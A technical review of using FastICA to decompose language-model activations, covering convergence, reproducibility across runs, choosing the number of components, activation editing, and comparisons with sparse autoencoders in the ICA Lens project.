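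The project's released fits appear to have run for a fixed number of iterations instead of until they passed a convergence test. The model card *ICA Lens for openai-community/gpt2* lists 768 components and exactly 20 iterations for each of the twelve layers, and *ICA Lens for google/gemma-2-2b* lists 2,304 components and exactly 50 iterations for each of 26 layers. Some layers are harder to fit than others, so a convergence test would probably have given different counts. The cards give no LIM values. In the paper's own fits, GPT-2 Small needed more than ten times as many iterations per layer as its card lists.

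The GPT-2 release uses about 5.5 million tokens, or 9.3d², which makes overfitting less likely than with a million. Its components may well be usable after 20 iterations, since strong sources tend to converge first. A reader can check a particular component by collecting activations, running one more FastICA iteration from the released W and measuring how far its row of W moves. A large movement could also reflect the new sample, so a sample of similar size to the original is best.

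### Other optimisers

Zarzoso and Comon's RobustICA chooses the step size exactly. They show that kurtosis-based FastICA amounts to following the gradient of the fourth moment with a fixed step size. RobustICA instead searches the whole line w + μg, where g is the gradient of the kurtosis and μ is the step size. The best μ is a root of a fourth-degree polynomial, which can be solved with a formula, so the algorithm can move directly to the point of highest kurtosis on the line. With two signals, the line covers every possible direction, so one step finds the best solution.

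The line RobustICA searches at each step covers only a tiny part of a layer's activation space. Zarzoso and Comon note that successive gradients are always perpendicular, which may slow the search in high dimensions. RobustICA also extracts one component at a time, so errors accumulate over hundreds of extractions. It relies on kurtosis, which outliers distort. Much of its advantage comes from not needing whitened data. When Zarzoso and Comon whitened the data first, FastICA became more efficient than RobustICA as the number of sources grew.

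Picard-O, which Ablin and colleagues developed, addresses the curvature problem by correcting FastICA's shortcut with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method that estimates the true curvature from how the slope changed over the last few steps. If a step would make the objective worse, Picard-O halves it until the objective improves, which prevents the back-and-forth swings. It also sets a minimum, typically 0.01, for the average of kᵢ and kⱼ in the shortcut, so that nearly Gaussian pairs don't cause huge steps. It stops when the slope is close to zero, so it doesn't depend on LIM.

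Ablin and colleagues compared FastICA and Picard-O on four kinds of data, using tanh and the same code for compute-heavy operations in both. On 50 simulated sources that followed x = As exactly, FastICA was slightly faster. On real data (brain scans with 60 signals, EEG recordings with 71, and image patches with 64), FastICA slowed down severely while Picard-O still converged quickly, in some cases orders of magnitude faster. *Accelerating likelihood optimization for ICA on real signals* describes the same contrast for other algorithms that use approximations of the curvature that take little compute.

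These problems are much smaller than a layer with 768 or 2,304 dimensions. An earlier version of the algorithm, which doesn't require the scores to be uncorrelated, has been used on problems somewhat closer to that size. *Faster ICA by preconditioning with Hessian approximations* (Ablin, Cardoso and Gramfort, 2017) reports large speed-ups even with hundreds of sources. Liu and Han list preconditioned ICA, which includes both versions, among the variants they have yet to explore.

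Picard-O would probably help most in layers where strong, overlapping features keep the rows moving. It can't improve on a converged FastICA fit, because the two methods had the same stationary points in all of Ablin and colleagues' experiments. In a nearly Gaussian subspace, it would only converge sooner to directions that look non-Gaussian by chance in that sample. The two normalised GPT-2 layers that failed even the p95 rule would make a good test. One could start Picard-O from the last W of each failed fit and check whether the moving rows converge and whether their excess kurtosis persists on other documents.

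## Checking that the same components return

Even after FastICA converges, a second run on the same layer may return different components because it started from a different point or used different text. The stability flags from Liu and Han's p95 rule can't detect this, because they describe only a single run.

*ICASSO* (Himberg and Hyvärinen, 2003) gives several reasons why runs disagree. Most ICA algorithms find only a local optimum, so the result depends on the random start. A finite sample adds statistical error even when the algorithm finds the best solution. Real data never follow x = As exactly, so the objective may have several equally good optima, and the components are then not well defined. In a layer of activations, this can happen when directions are nearly Gaussian or when features overlap strongly.

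Himberg and Hyvärinen point out that running FastICA several times and keeping the fit with the best objective gives no information about which components in that fit are reliable.

### The Icasso procedure

Himberg and Hyvärinen wrote a software package, Icasso, that runs FastICA many times and looks for components that keep coming back. It works as follows:

1. The user chooses the FastICA settings, such as the contrast function and the number of components.
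2. Icasso runs FastICA repeatedly. Each run uses a new random start, a bootstrap sample (n data points drawn with replacement from the original n), or both.
3. It computes σᵢⱼ, the absolute correlation between the scores of components i and j, for all components from all runs. If the rows of R are all the reading directions, scaled so that every score has variance 1, these correlations are the absolute entries of RΣRᵀ.
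4. It puts every component in its own cluster, then repeatedly merges the two clusters with the highest average correlation. By default, it stops when d clusters remain.
5. It rates each cluster C with a quality index,

   I_q(C) = (average σ within C) − (average σ between C and all other components).

6. It represents each cluster by the member most similar to the others.

The index is 1 for a cluster of identical components that are uncorrelated with all others. However, the average within a cluster includes each component's correlation with itself, so a cluster with only one member also scores close to 1. A component that appeared in only one of ten runs can therefore look perfectly reproducible unless the user also checks the size of its cluster.

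Himberg and Hyvärinen tested Icasso on two minutes of magnetic brain recordings from 122 channels, which they reduced to 20 dimensions. They ran FastICA 15 times from random starts and judged 11 of the 20 clusters the most robust. These included signals from eye movements, the heartbeat and a digital watch. The fourth-ranked cluster also came back in repeated experiments, although its physiological cause was unknown. Two components related to biting became less reliable under other settings, especially when tanh replaced kurtosis.

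The digital watch shows that a component can be reliable without being interesting. The equivalent in a language model might be a component that marks the first token of a document.

Aalto University's *Icasso documentation*, last updated in 2010, gives a practical limit of 1,000 to 2,000 components in total because the clustering is slow. Ten full-width runs on GPT-2 Small produce 7,680 components. Their correlation table takes 236 MB in single precision, and the table for ten runs on Gemma 2 2B takes 2.1 GB, so this limit matters less on current hardware. The documentation also notes that the cluster representatives usually aren't exactly perpendicular in whitened coordinates. Anyone using them as the rows of W has to make them perpendicular first.

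### Two starts and two halves of the text

Bootstrapping is a fairly weak test for activations. A bootstrap sample contains about 63% of the original data points, so a component that fits a single extreme token could return in around 63% of the runs. Comparing fits on two sets of documents that don't overlap is a stricter test. In *ISCTEST*, a package for testing whether components are consistent across datasets, Hyvärinen also suggests splitting the data in two and fitting ICA to each part.

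For a layer of activations, one could do this:

1. Split the documents at random into halves A and B, after setting a few aside as a test set.
2. Fit ICA twice to each half, from different random starts.
3. Apply all four reading maps to the activations from the test set.
4. For each pair of fits, compute the absolute correlation between every component of one and every component of the other.
5. Match the components one to one with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the pairing with the highest total correlation.
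6. Report the share of pairs above a threshold, separately for fits on the same half and fits on different halves.

The results have different explanations depending on which comparison fails:

| New start, same half | Other half | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Component returns | Component returns | The component reflects the layer's activations on this kind of text |
| Component returns | Component is missing | It fits a few tokens or documents, or a feature too rare to occur often in both halves |
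| Component is missing | Component is missing | The direction is nearly Gaussian, or FastICA has several optima to choose from |

Checking whether components return by changing only the random start can be very misleading. With 1,000 activations at d = 768, each component can settle on a single token. If every run settled on a random 768 of the 1,000 tokens, about 77% of the components would return from a new start, but none would return when ICA was run on the other half of the data.

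Liu and Han used enough text for this test. The model card *ICA Lens for google/gemma-2-2b* lists 5.3 million candidate tokens, so each half could supply a million activations. Each half's activations would come from about 5,000 documents instead of 10,000, which would make components that fit a single document more likely. At the GPU speed assumed earlier, the four fits would take about two minutes for a layer of GPT-2 Small and 16 minutes for a layer of Gemma 2 2B.

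### How high the correlation should be

Even unrelated components match to some degree, because the best of several hundred candidates is always somewhat similar. The cosine between a fixed direction and a random one in d dimensions is roughly Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. Among M random directions, the largest absolute cosine is therefore about

√(2 ln(2M) / d).

The formula gives a chance level of 0.14 for M = d = 768 and 0.09 for M = d = 2,304. It also applies to scores, because in whitened coordinates the correlation between two components' scores equals the cosine between their rows of W. More text doesn't lower the chance level, which depends on d and M but not on n.

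The threshold for calling two components the same should be much higher than 0.7. At a correlation of 0.7, the two rows are still about 45 degrees apart, and one score explains only half of the variance of the other. A threshold of 0.71 does guarantee one-to-one matches without the Hungarian algorithm if both fits have full width. The squared correlations between one component and all components of the other fit then add up to 1 (almost exactly, if the two fits used different text), so each component in either fit can have at most one squared correlation above a half.

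A well-estimated source should match with a correlation far above 0.7. For a million activations at d = 768, the best achievable error that Auddy and Yuan derived is of order 0.028, which would give a correlation above 0.99 between two independent estimates, though FastICA's error may be larger. Reporting the shares of components above 0.7 and above 0.95 would show how many return only approximately.

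Random directions are too easy a baseline for comparing two runs on the same sample, because both runs can find the same chance pattern in the sample. A stricter baseline repeats all four fits on Gaussian data with the same covariance as the layer's activations.

### Scores, reading directions and writing directions

The components of two fits can be compared by their scores, by their reading directions (the rows of R) or by their writing directions (the columns of D). These comparisons can give very different results.

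Comparing reading directions can make two nearly identical components look different. Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates, x₁ and x₂, have variances of 1 and 0.0001. The reading directions (1, 0) and (1, 3) have a cosine similarity of only 0.32, but their scores, x₁ and x₁ + 3x₂, have a correlation above 0.999 because x₂ varies so little.

Writing directions can have the opposite problem. At full width, D = ΣRᵀ, so they lean towards the axes with the most variance. In the same example, the scores x₁ + 100x₂ and x₁ − 100x₂ are uncorrelated, but their writing directions, (1, 0.01) and (1, −0.01), have a cosine of 0.9998.

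The chance level for writing directions is also higher. Their formula uses the effective dimension (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ² instead of d, where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. If a layer has an effective dimension of 50, the best of 768 random matches has a cosine of about 0.54.

Correlating scores on the same activations avoids both problems, so it is the best way to decide whether a component has returned. Someone who plans to edit activations should also compare the writing directions, which are the columns of the mixing matrix. Hyvärinen's package can test either these columns or the component values. He recommends the columns for EEG and the values for functional MRI spatial maps.

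### Evidence from word embeddings

The available measurements on language data come from word embeddings. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, applied ICA separately to the embeddings of several languages and found almost the same components in each. Li, Matsuda and Yanaka (2024), in *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA*, objected that the earlier study hadn't checked whether the components return within a single language.

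Li and colleagues ran Icasso on 300-dimensional FastText embeddings of 50,000 words each in English, Japanese and Chinese, with ten runs and 300 clusters per language. The quality index exceeded 0.8 for 118 clusters (39%) in English, 104 (35%) in Chinese and 64 (21%) in Japanese, so most components did not return reliably. The small sample may be part of the reason. With d = 300, 50,000 words are only 0.56d², while EEG researchers aim for 20 to 30 times d².

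They then looked for matching components across languages, using a significance test that Hyvärinen and Ramkumar had developed for comparing brain recordings from different people. They took 118 components from each language, which meant including many Japanese components with a quality index below 0.8. Of these 354 components, 120 fell into 47 groups, and 26 of the groups included all three languages. One group combines an English component for "war", "army" and "navy" with a Japanese one for "trench", "division" and "infantry" and a Chinese one for "cavalry", "infantry" and "army".

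Such matches are stronger evidence than agreement between random starts, because the embeddings come from different text. But passing the test shows only that two components are related, and they can still differ greatly. A correlation of 0.147 was enough to establish a group, and two components with that correlation share about 2% of their variance. Some groups look loose, such as one that combines the English component for "boat", "sail" and "buoy" with Japanese and Chinese components about fishing and whaling.

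Li and colleagues also asked five people who knew all three languages whether the grouped components had similar meanings. They report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.364, which they interpret as fair agreement between the components and human judgement. But kappa measures how much the raters agree with one another, so it doesn't show how many groups they accepted.

BERT's vectors depend on context, as a language model's activations do. An attempt to extend the work to BERT failed because ICA did not converge. Li and colleagues attribute this mainly to a lack of data.

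### What is known about language models

Liu and Han do not report how well their components agree across random starts or text samples. They drew the token positions with one fixed random seed, and the card for Gemma 2 2B lists a single fit per layer. It is therefore unknown how many of the 127 components with high-confidence labels would return in a second fit.

Informal evidence suggests that some components recur across models. Liu and Han broke down the word "bank" into its strongest components and found the labels "Letter B" and "Follows 'a'" in GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. But two components with the same label may respond to different tokens. A proper test would be to run the same text through two models and correlate the components' scores at positions where both models end a token.

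The ICA Lens project suggests fitting ICA to different datasets to collect more components than a single fit allows. This would make a repeat test more important, because without one a researcher couldn't tell whether a new component came from the new text or would have appeared anyway with a different random start.

Researchers have studied the same problem much more thoroughly in sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 entries on a feed-forward block of Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random seed. They counted an entry as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same counterpart with a cosine of at least 0.7. By this standard, 42% of entries were shared, compared with 30% for an SAE with 131,000 entries on Llama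 3 8B. When they compared nine SAEs for Pythia 160M, about 35% of the entries in each had no counterpart in any of the others.

The overlap was smaller for larger dictionaries, and greater for SAEs trained with the L1 penalty, an older way of encouraging sparsity. Some entries that didn't return were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its automatic explanation scored 0.865 out of 1 for accuracy. A clear label is therefore not evidence that an SAE entry will return, and the same may be true of ICA components.

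Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more agreement than Paulo and Belrose did. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 entries on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. On average, an entry reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. Most entries returned in nearly every run, a smaller group returned in almost none, and few fell in between. The difference between the two studies may come from the model, the smaller dictionary or the looser matching criterion, which used only decoder directions. None of these percentages can be compared directly with Li and colleagues' ICA results, because the data and matching rules differ.

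Gerasimov and colleagues also found that removing unstable entries damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable entries. Although the unstable entries rarely returned individually, together they occupied a similar subspace in every run. The SAEs seem to have divided the same region of activation space in different ways.

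In full-width ICA on the same data, the unstable components must span the same space in any two runs where all the others return, because the rows of W are perpendicular. Comparing small groups of components is more informative. If two components from one run each correlate at about 0.7 with the same two components from another, both pairs span the same plane, and the runs differ only in the rotation within it. The plane is reproducible even though the individual components aren't, so it makes more sense to interpret the two components together.

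## Choosing the number of components

FastICA returns as many components as the user requests, m, up to the width of the data, d. If a layer's activations followed x = As, the right m would be the number of sources. Nobody knows that number for any layer of a language model, and under superposition it probably exceeds d, so every m that FastICA allows would be too small. In that case, m would only set how finely ICA divides the activations.

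In ICA, the number of components chosen affects every component. *Independent Component Analysis for Unraveling the Complexity of Cancer Omics Datasets*, a 2019 review, contrasts this with principal component analysis (PCA), where computing more components leaves the earlier ones unchanged. An ICA component from a fit with 384 components may have no exact counterpart in a fit with 768.

### How the software reduces m

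One might expect a fit with m = 384 to return the 384 least Gaussian directions in the layer, but the standard software does something different. scikit-learn sorts the principal axes by variance and keeps the first m when it whitens the data, so the whitening matrix becomes

K = Λₘ^(−1/2) Uₘᵀ,

where Uₘ holds the m axes with the most variance and Λₘ their eigenvalues. FastICA then rotates within those m dimensions and never sees the rest. Liu and Han almost certainly make the same cut. Their whitened matrix already has only m columns, and they built their code on *fastica_torch*, a package that replicates scikit-learn's FastICA on GPUs.

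The number of components is also the number of principal axes kept. One could separate the two choices by whitening at full width and extracting m components one at a time. This would keep every axis, but errors would build up from one extraction to the next.

### Too few and too many

Cutting dimensions can create superposition. Suppose a layer has three independent sources in three dimensions, and the discarded axis is an equal mixture of all three in whitened coordinates. The sources' directions in the remaining plane are 120 degrees apart, but FastICA can fit only two perpendicular rows to them. Every direction in the plane has exactly half the excess kurtosis of a single source, so kurtosis can't pick out any of them. For sparse sources, log-cosh favours a pair of rows in which one points at the first source and the other measures the difference between the second and third (calculated).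 The second row is a merged component, with the second source at its positive end and the third at its negative end.

Liu and Han label the two ends of each component separately to allow for different patterns. Two unrelated labels on one component could mean that m is too small, although superposition in the model would also produce them.

In a wide layer, discarding principal components also makes the remaining sources look more Gaussian. If 768 sources, each with an excess kurtosis of 297, lie at random angles to the principal axes, keeping 384 axes reduces the highest excess kurtosis along a typical source's direction to about 75, and keeping 192 reduces it to about 19.

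The best evidence on how m affects real components comes from genetics. *Determining the optimal number of independent components for reproducible transcriptomic data analysis* (Kairov, Cantini and colleagues, 2017) applied FastICA to gene activity in 37 cancer datasets, with m between 2 and 100. Each tumour sample is a dimension and each gene is a data point, as each token is for a language model.

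In the researchers' largest breast cancer dataset, a general immune signal appeared in a single component from m = 4. From m = 30 it matched several components, which they could link to three types of immune cell, so splitting can reveal finer distinctions. A component for cell division was hard to detect at small m, but once it appeared it did not split, even at m = 100.

In *Optimal dimensionality selection for independent component analysis of transcriptomic data*, McConn, Lamoureux and colleagues (2021) found that when the number of components, m, was low, bacterial genes controlled by two different regulators, XylR and CsqR, were merged into one component. At higher m, each group had its own component.

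When m is too large, components driven by a single gene appear. These correspond to the one-token spikes in a layer of activations. In McConn and colleagues' largest dataset (815 samples), nearly all the new components above m = 500 were driven by a single gene. However, such components can be real. Kairov and colleagues found 98 genes that drove single-gene components in the breast cancer data. The list was rich in genes already linked to breast cancer, and some of the components reappeared in other datasets. A component for one rare word might also be real, which can be checked on held-out text.

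### Choosing m by variance

The simplest rule is to keep enough principal axes to explain a fixed share of the variance, such as 95%. McConn and colleagues tested this rule on four bacterial datasets, where biologists already know many of the groups of genes that ICA should recover. On one dataset the rule chose too few components, and ICA found only about half of the known groups it could have found. On the largest dataset it chose too many, and 51 of the 179 components were each driven by a single gene.

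Probabilistic criteria don't require picking a percentage. In *Automatic choice of dimensionality for PCA*, Minka (2000) treats PCA as a model of how the data arose and estimates how probable the data are for each possible number of dimensions. The exact calculation requires a difficult integral over all sets of directions, so he approximates it. If the model holds and there are enough data, the method finds the true number of dimensions. Kazianka and Pilz (2009) corrected his formula in *A Corrected Criterion for Selecting the Optimum Number of Principal Components*.

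This criterion assumes that a few directions have extra variance on top of noise that is equally strong in every direction. Noise in a layer's activations is unlikely to be that uniform. With a million activations, the standard error of an eigenvalue is only about 0.14% of its value, so even small differences in noise between axes could lead the criterion to keep nearly all of the axes.

All variance-based rules share a more basic flaw, which is that a rare feature contributes very little variance. A feature that is present on 0.1% of tokens with size 3, and zero elsewhere, has a variance of

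0.001 × 0.999 × 3² ≈ 0.009.

Its excess kurtosis is about 995, so full-width ICA should find it easily given enough activations. But if it has a principal axis to itself, PCA ranks that axis below any Gaussian axis with a variance of 0.01, and a variance-based rule would probably discard it.

The feature is no safer if it is spread over many axes. Under x = As, the share of a source that survives the cut is

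s = Σⱼ (uⱼᵀa)² / λⱼ, summed over the axes that remain,

where a is the source's column of A, uⱼ is a principal axis and λⱼ is its variance. The squared length of a equals the feature's variance, 0.009. If all the remaining axes have a variance of at least 1, s can't exceed 0.009. The feature then contributes at most s²κ ≈ 0.08 to the excess kurtosis of any component, which is too little to recognise it.

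Someone who already has a full-width fit can measure this loss without refitting. If the axes are in order of variance, the sum of the squares of the first m entries in a row of W is the share of that component on the first m axes. If many components with clear labels have low shares, cutting to m would lose them.

### Choosing m by what recurs

A second approach is to fit ICA at many values of m and choose the largest value that still gives reliable components. The 2019 review says that methods based on the independent components are more consistent in practice than those based on PCA, although they take more computation.

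Kairov and colleagues ran FastICA 100 times at each number of components, m, and used Icasso's quality index to rate how well each component recurred. As m grew, the average quality fell, but the ten best components hardly changed. At high m, a large group of components had an index of only 0.2 to 0.4. Kairov and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the sorted quality scores from all values of m, one for the steep part of the curves and one for this low-quality group. They recommend the m at which the two lines cross.

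For the largest breast cancer dataset, the recommended number of components, m, was 29, but a known inflammation signal appeared reliably only above m = 38. The recommended components explained between 45% and 75% of the variance, depending on the dataset, so no fixed percentage of variance would have matched the recommendations for all of them. McConn and colleagues found that the method gave no stable answer on two of their four datasets and too small an m on the other two.

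Their alternative, OptICA, compares components across values of m. *iModulonMiner and PyModulon*, a 2024 software paper, describes the procedure:

1. Run FastICA repeatedly at each m, from 10 up to roughly the number of samples, in steps of 10.
2. Group components whose absolute correlation is at least about 0.9, and keep the groups that contain components from at least half of the runs.
3. Count how many of these components have a correlation above 0.7 with a component at the largest m.
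4. Count how many depend on a single gene.
5. Choose the m at which the first count equals the number of components that depend on more than one gene.

*Bacterial stress rewires diatom chronobiology and ecosystem function*, a 2026 study, counts a component as single-gene if its largest weight is more than twice the second largest. This test would also work on a layer of activations. In GPT-2 Small, a row that points directly at one activation gives it a score of about 28, whereas the largest of a million Gaussian scores is typically about 5. The test would miss components that fit one document, because they have many high scores, so comparing the highest score in each document would be better.

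OptICA matched or beat the other two rules on most of McConn and colleagues' measures. The comparison somewhat favours OptICA, because one measure counted single-gene components, which OptICA is designed to limit. In the smallest dataset, no single-gene components appeared at any m, so they could not be used to tell when m was too large. Language models also lack a list of known features to check the result against.

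The diatom study used 100 FastICA runs at each of 16 values of m. At the GPU speed assumed earlier, the same number of runs at 16 evenly spaced values would take about 4 hours for one layer of GPT-2 Small and 39 hours for one layer of Gemma 2 2B. A smaller search, with ten runs at each of m = 2,304, 1,152, 576 and 288, would take under an hour for a Gemma layer.

Finding the best m may not be necessary. When Kairov and colleagues compared their recommended m with m = 100, 90% of the components had a clear counterpart in the larger fit, and the most stable ones usually matched with a correlation above 0.8. About 15% had split. McConn and colleagues also found that components, once they appeared, nearly always persisted at higher m. If the same holds for language models, one can fit at a large m and discard the components that don't recur. Kairov and colleagues' ranking by stability predicted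 which components would return in other breast cancer datasets, but rankings by kurtosis or explained variance did not.

Splits are easy to detect in a layer, as long as both fits use the same activations. Padding each row of the smaller W with zeros to the length of a full-width row, then taking its dot product with every row of the full-width W, gives the correlations between the components' scores. For each component of the smaller fit, the squared correlations add up to 1. A component that persists has one squared correlation near 1, and one that splits evenly in two has two near 0.5. If the squares are spread over dozens of full-width components, the smaller fit had probably blended them.

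### Halving until the fit converges

Liu and Han choose the number of components, m, by testing whether FastICA converges. They start at m = d and halve m until a fit passes either the strict stopping rule or the p95 rule. If no fit passes by m = 16, they reject the layer. For GPT-2 Small, the candidates are 768, 384, 192, 96, 48 and 24. Halving m cuts the computation per iteration to about a quarter, so if each fit runs for the same number of iterations, the whole series takes only about a third more computation than the full-width fit alone.

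They report that many layers converged at full width and others needed fewer components. The component numbers in their audit indicate how far each model was from full width. For example, GPT-2's layer 7 has a component numbered 766, so that layer must have kept all 768 components. The table shows what we can infer this way.

| Model | d | Components kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | All 768 in layers 0, 2, 3 and 5 to 10 |
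| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 2,048 | All 2,048 in at least nine layers |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | Probably 1,152 in layers 2, 5, 6 and 25, and 576 or fewer in most others |

Ten of GPT-2's twelve layers passed at full width with a million normalised activations. The two layers that needed fewer components must therefore be among layers 1, 4 and 11.

The Gemma figures are less direct evidence but hard to explain otherwise. The audit includes 47 randomly drawn components from Gemma's layers, none numbered above 890. Among the 34 from layers other than 2, 5, 6 and 25, the highest number is 575, which would be the last of 576 components numbered from 0. If each of those layers had kept 1,152 components, the chance of drawing 34 numbers below 576 would be about one in 17 billion.

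The cut in dimensions makes Gemma's sample size look less inadequate. A million activations are only 0.19 times d², but after the cut FastICA works in m = 576 dimensions, and a million is about 3 times m². This may be one reason most of the audited Gemma components were readable. But the cut also excluded three quarters of the principal axes in those layers from ICA.

Liu and Han accurately describe the accepted number of components as a diagnostic of fitting difficulty. It is not an estimate of how many sources a layer has. For a layer with 200 strong sources and 568 nearly Gaussian dimensions, the fit would probably fail at full width because too many rows of the unmixing matrix would keep changing. Halving the number of components removes the axes with the least variance, which need not be the Gaussian ones, so it could discard sources and keep the directions that caused the failure.

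The number of components accepted, m, also depends on the iteration limit and the sample. More of GPT-2's normalised layers passed at full width with 1,000 activations than with 3,000. The rule would therefore have chosen full width more often for the smaller sample, where components can fit individual tokens.

The number of components a fit keeps can depend heavily on the stopping rule. The later fits for Gemma apparently didn't have to pass a convergence test, and according to *ICA Lens for google/gemma-2-2b*, they kept all 2,304 components in every layer. The earlier fits used the same number of activations from the same dataset but probably kept 576 components in most layers. The later fits also leave out the special token at the start of each document, which could have made fitting easier, so the stopping rule may not account for the whole difference.

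Halving is also a coarse search. A layer that fails at 2,304 and 1,152 but passes at 576 might have passed at 1,000. Kairov and colleagues noticed that a moderate reduction helps FastICA converge, and they set m to 90% of the number of samples when it would otherwise have exceeded that number. For GPT-2 Small, the equivalent would be 691 components instead of 384. Trying 90% first, or testing values between the last failure and the first success, would keep more of the layer but require a few extra fits.

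### Editing with fewer than d components

A reduced fit can still read activations, but it can't fully rebuild them. Its writing map, the pseudoinverse of R, is

D = Uₘ Λₘ^(1/2) Wᵀ.

Converting a centred activation into scores and back multiplies it by DR = UₘUₘᵀ, which projects it onto the m principal axes that the fit kept. W cancels out, so the reconstruction error depends only on the choice of axes, not on the rotation. The average squared error is the sum of the discarded eigenvalues.

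Someone who changes one score, rebuilds the activation from all the scores and puts it back into the model also removes everything on the discarded axes. This removal can affect the model's output even if the score stays the same. The discarded part may have a small norm, but later layers could still use a feature it contains.

The remedy is to add only the difference to the original activation:

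x′ = x + ‖x‖ · (sⱼ′ − sⱼ) · Dⱼ,

where sⱼ and sⱼ′ are the old and new scores of component j, Dⱼ is its column of D, and the length ‖x‖ undoes the row normalisation. This leaves the discarded axes untouched. It also means that the edit can't remove any part of a feature that lies on those axes, so setting a component's score to zero may leave a trace of the feature behind.

ICA Lens leaves for future work whether the pseudoinverse is accurate and well-conditioned enough for stable edits. A map is well-conditioned if small errors in its input stay small in its output. For D and R, this depends on √(λ₁/λₘ), the ratio of the largest to the smallest standard deviation among the axes kept. If a layer's largest variance is a million times its smallest, the ratio is 1,000 when every axis is kept. Dropping all axes with less than a hundredth of the largest variance lowers it to 10 or less. A smaller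 m therefore makes the map better conditioned but less complete.

A small m also makes large edits less selective. Liu and Han tested edits that remove up to 500 features at once, counting the two sides of each component as separate features. They note on their project page that at 500, the edit uses much of the ICA basis and unintended effects rise. Those 500 features are 43% of the total with 576 components, 11% at Gemma's full width, and 3% for an SAE with about 16,000 entries.

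## Testing whether the components are interpretable and useful

A component that converges and reappears in every run may still be uninterpretable, or useless for predicting or editing what a model does. The tests so far range from automated descriptions to benchmarks designed for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and most compare ICA with SAEs.

### The 2023 comparison

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained SAEs on small Pythia models and used ICA as one of several baselines. (This is the baseline that Liu and Han attribute to Huben and colleagues, because the published version lists the authors in a different order.) They scored 150 directions per method in each layer, as follows:

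1. Record the direction's values on 64-token fragments from 50,000 lines of web text, rescaled to run from 0 to 10.
2. Show GPT-4 five of the 20 fragments with the highest values and ask it to describe what the direction responds to.
3. Give the description to GPT-3.5 and have it predict the value at every token of ten other fragments, five with high values and five chosen at random.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the actual values.

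A perfect description scores 1. The first five entries of one SAE scored between −0.11 and 0.57. An entry for the letter W and words that begin with it scored 0.55.

SAE entries scored far higher than any baseline in the early layers of the residual stream. ICA scored about the same as the SAE in layer 4, and the SAE had almost no advantage in the final layer. ICA was the best of the baselines, which also included PCA, random directions and the individual coordinates of the activation vector. When Cunningham and colleagues used only random fragments in step 3, all scores fell, but the SAEs stayed ahead, especially in early layers.

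A lack of data probably wasn't why ICA did worse in the residual stream. FastICA converged slowly, so it was fitted to less text than the SAEs, but that text still gave about 4 million activations. For Pythia-70M, with d = 512, this is 15 times d², a much higher ratio than in Liu and Han's fits. Overfitting is a more plausible problem in the feed-forward blocks, where the fit used about 1 million activations with 2,048 dimensions, or 0.24d². The SAEs also had trouble with these blocks, where many of their dictionary entries never became active, although many of the others were more interpretable than single neurons.

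An SAE sets values below a learned threshold to zero, whereas an ICA component has some score at every token. To check whether this explained the gap between them, Cunningham and colleagues kept only a fixed number of ICA components active at each token, equal to the SAE's average. This closed only a small part of the gap. ICA may also have been at a disadvantage because of how signs were handled. The paper's appendix describes a PCA direction as active on only one side of zero. If they treated ICA components the same way, about half of those with a one-sided pattern would have been scored on the wrong side.

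Liu and Han did not repeat this test with their own fits, so it is unclear how much row normalisation or better convergence would raise ICA's scores.

The paper also makes an early argument for looking at kurtosis, based on the same central-limit reasoning as ICA. Across SAEs of several sizes, it reports a correlation between an entry's kurtosis and its interpretability score of 0.24 in the text and 0.15 in a table. Even at 0.24, kurtosis accounts for only about 6% of the variation in scores.

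### What the kurtosis comparison adds

Liu and Han found that ICA directions had the highest kurtosis, followed by SAE decoder directions and then random directions. ICA's lead is partly circular, because FastICA searches for non-Gaussian directions. It confirms that the search worked, but is little evidence that the directions are meaningful. Liu and Han also don't report using held-out text. They computed kurtosis on one million token positions from Pile-10k, the same dataset and sample size they used for fitting.

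Chance is still unlikely to explain the typical component's excess kurtosis. The 50 components audited in GPT-2 Small have a median of 23.5. A component that fits a single token would have about 0.6 at this sample size, and one that fits a single document would have about 5.6 under the assumptions used earlier. All but three of the 50 exceed 5.6.

The comparison with SAEs also favours ICA for another reason. For ICA, Liu and Han used reading directions, which cancel out the other components. For SAEs, they used decoder directions, which are writing directions and cancel nothing. The two-microphone example shows how much this can matter. If both sources are zero 99% of the time and otherwise ±10, the reading direction of source s₁ gives an excess kurtosis of 97. Its writing direction is (2, 2), and projecting the recordings onto that gives

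2x₁ + 2x₂ = 8s₁ + 8s₂,

an equal mixture with an excess kurtosis of 48.5. The same source therefore loses half its kurtosis when one projects onto the wrong kind of direction. Using encoder directions for the SAEs would be fairer.

Even that would ignore the threshold. One public SAE for Gemma 2 2B has 16,384 entries, of which about 125 (0.76%) are active at a typical token. An entry active on 0.76% of tokens would have an excess kurtosis of about 130 if its strength when active were constant, and about 390 if that strength followed a Gaussian. Most ICA components in the audit have far lower values than either.

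SAE decoder directions have higher kurtosis than random directions, even though SAE training doesn't target kurtosis. This suggests that ICA and SAEs pick up some of the same structure, but it doesn't show how closely their individual directions match.

### How much context a component needs

Kurtosis doesn't distinguish a component for a single word from one that depends on a whole paragraph. Liu and Han therefore introduced the effective receptive field (ERF), the number of tokens a model needs to read before a component responds as it does in the full text. They compute it in four steps:

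1. Find the component's largest score, ignoring sign, and collect other examples on the same side that reach at least half that value. This usually gives about 20 examples.
2. For each example, run the model on the last token alone, then on the last two tokens, and so on up to eleven.
3. Record the shortest fragment for which the component is among the 15 strongest at the last token, with the right sign. If none works, record eleven.
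4. Average over the examples.

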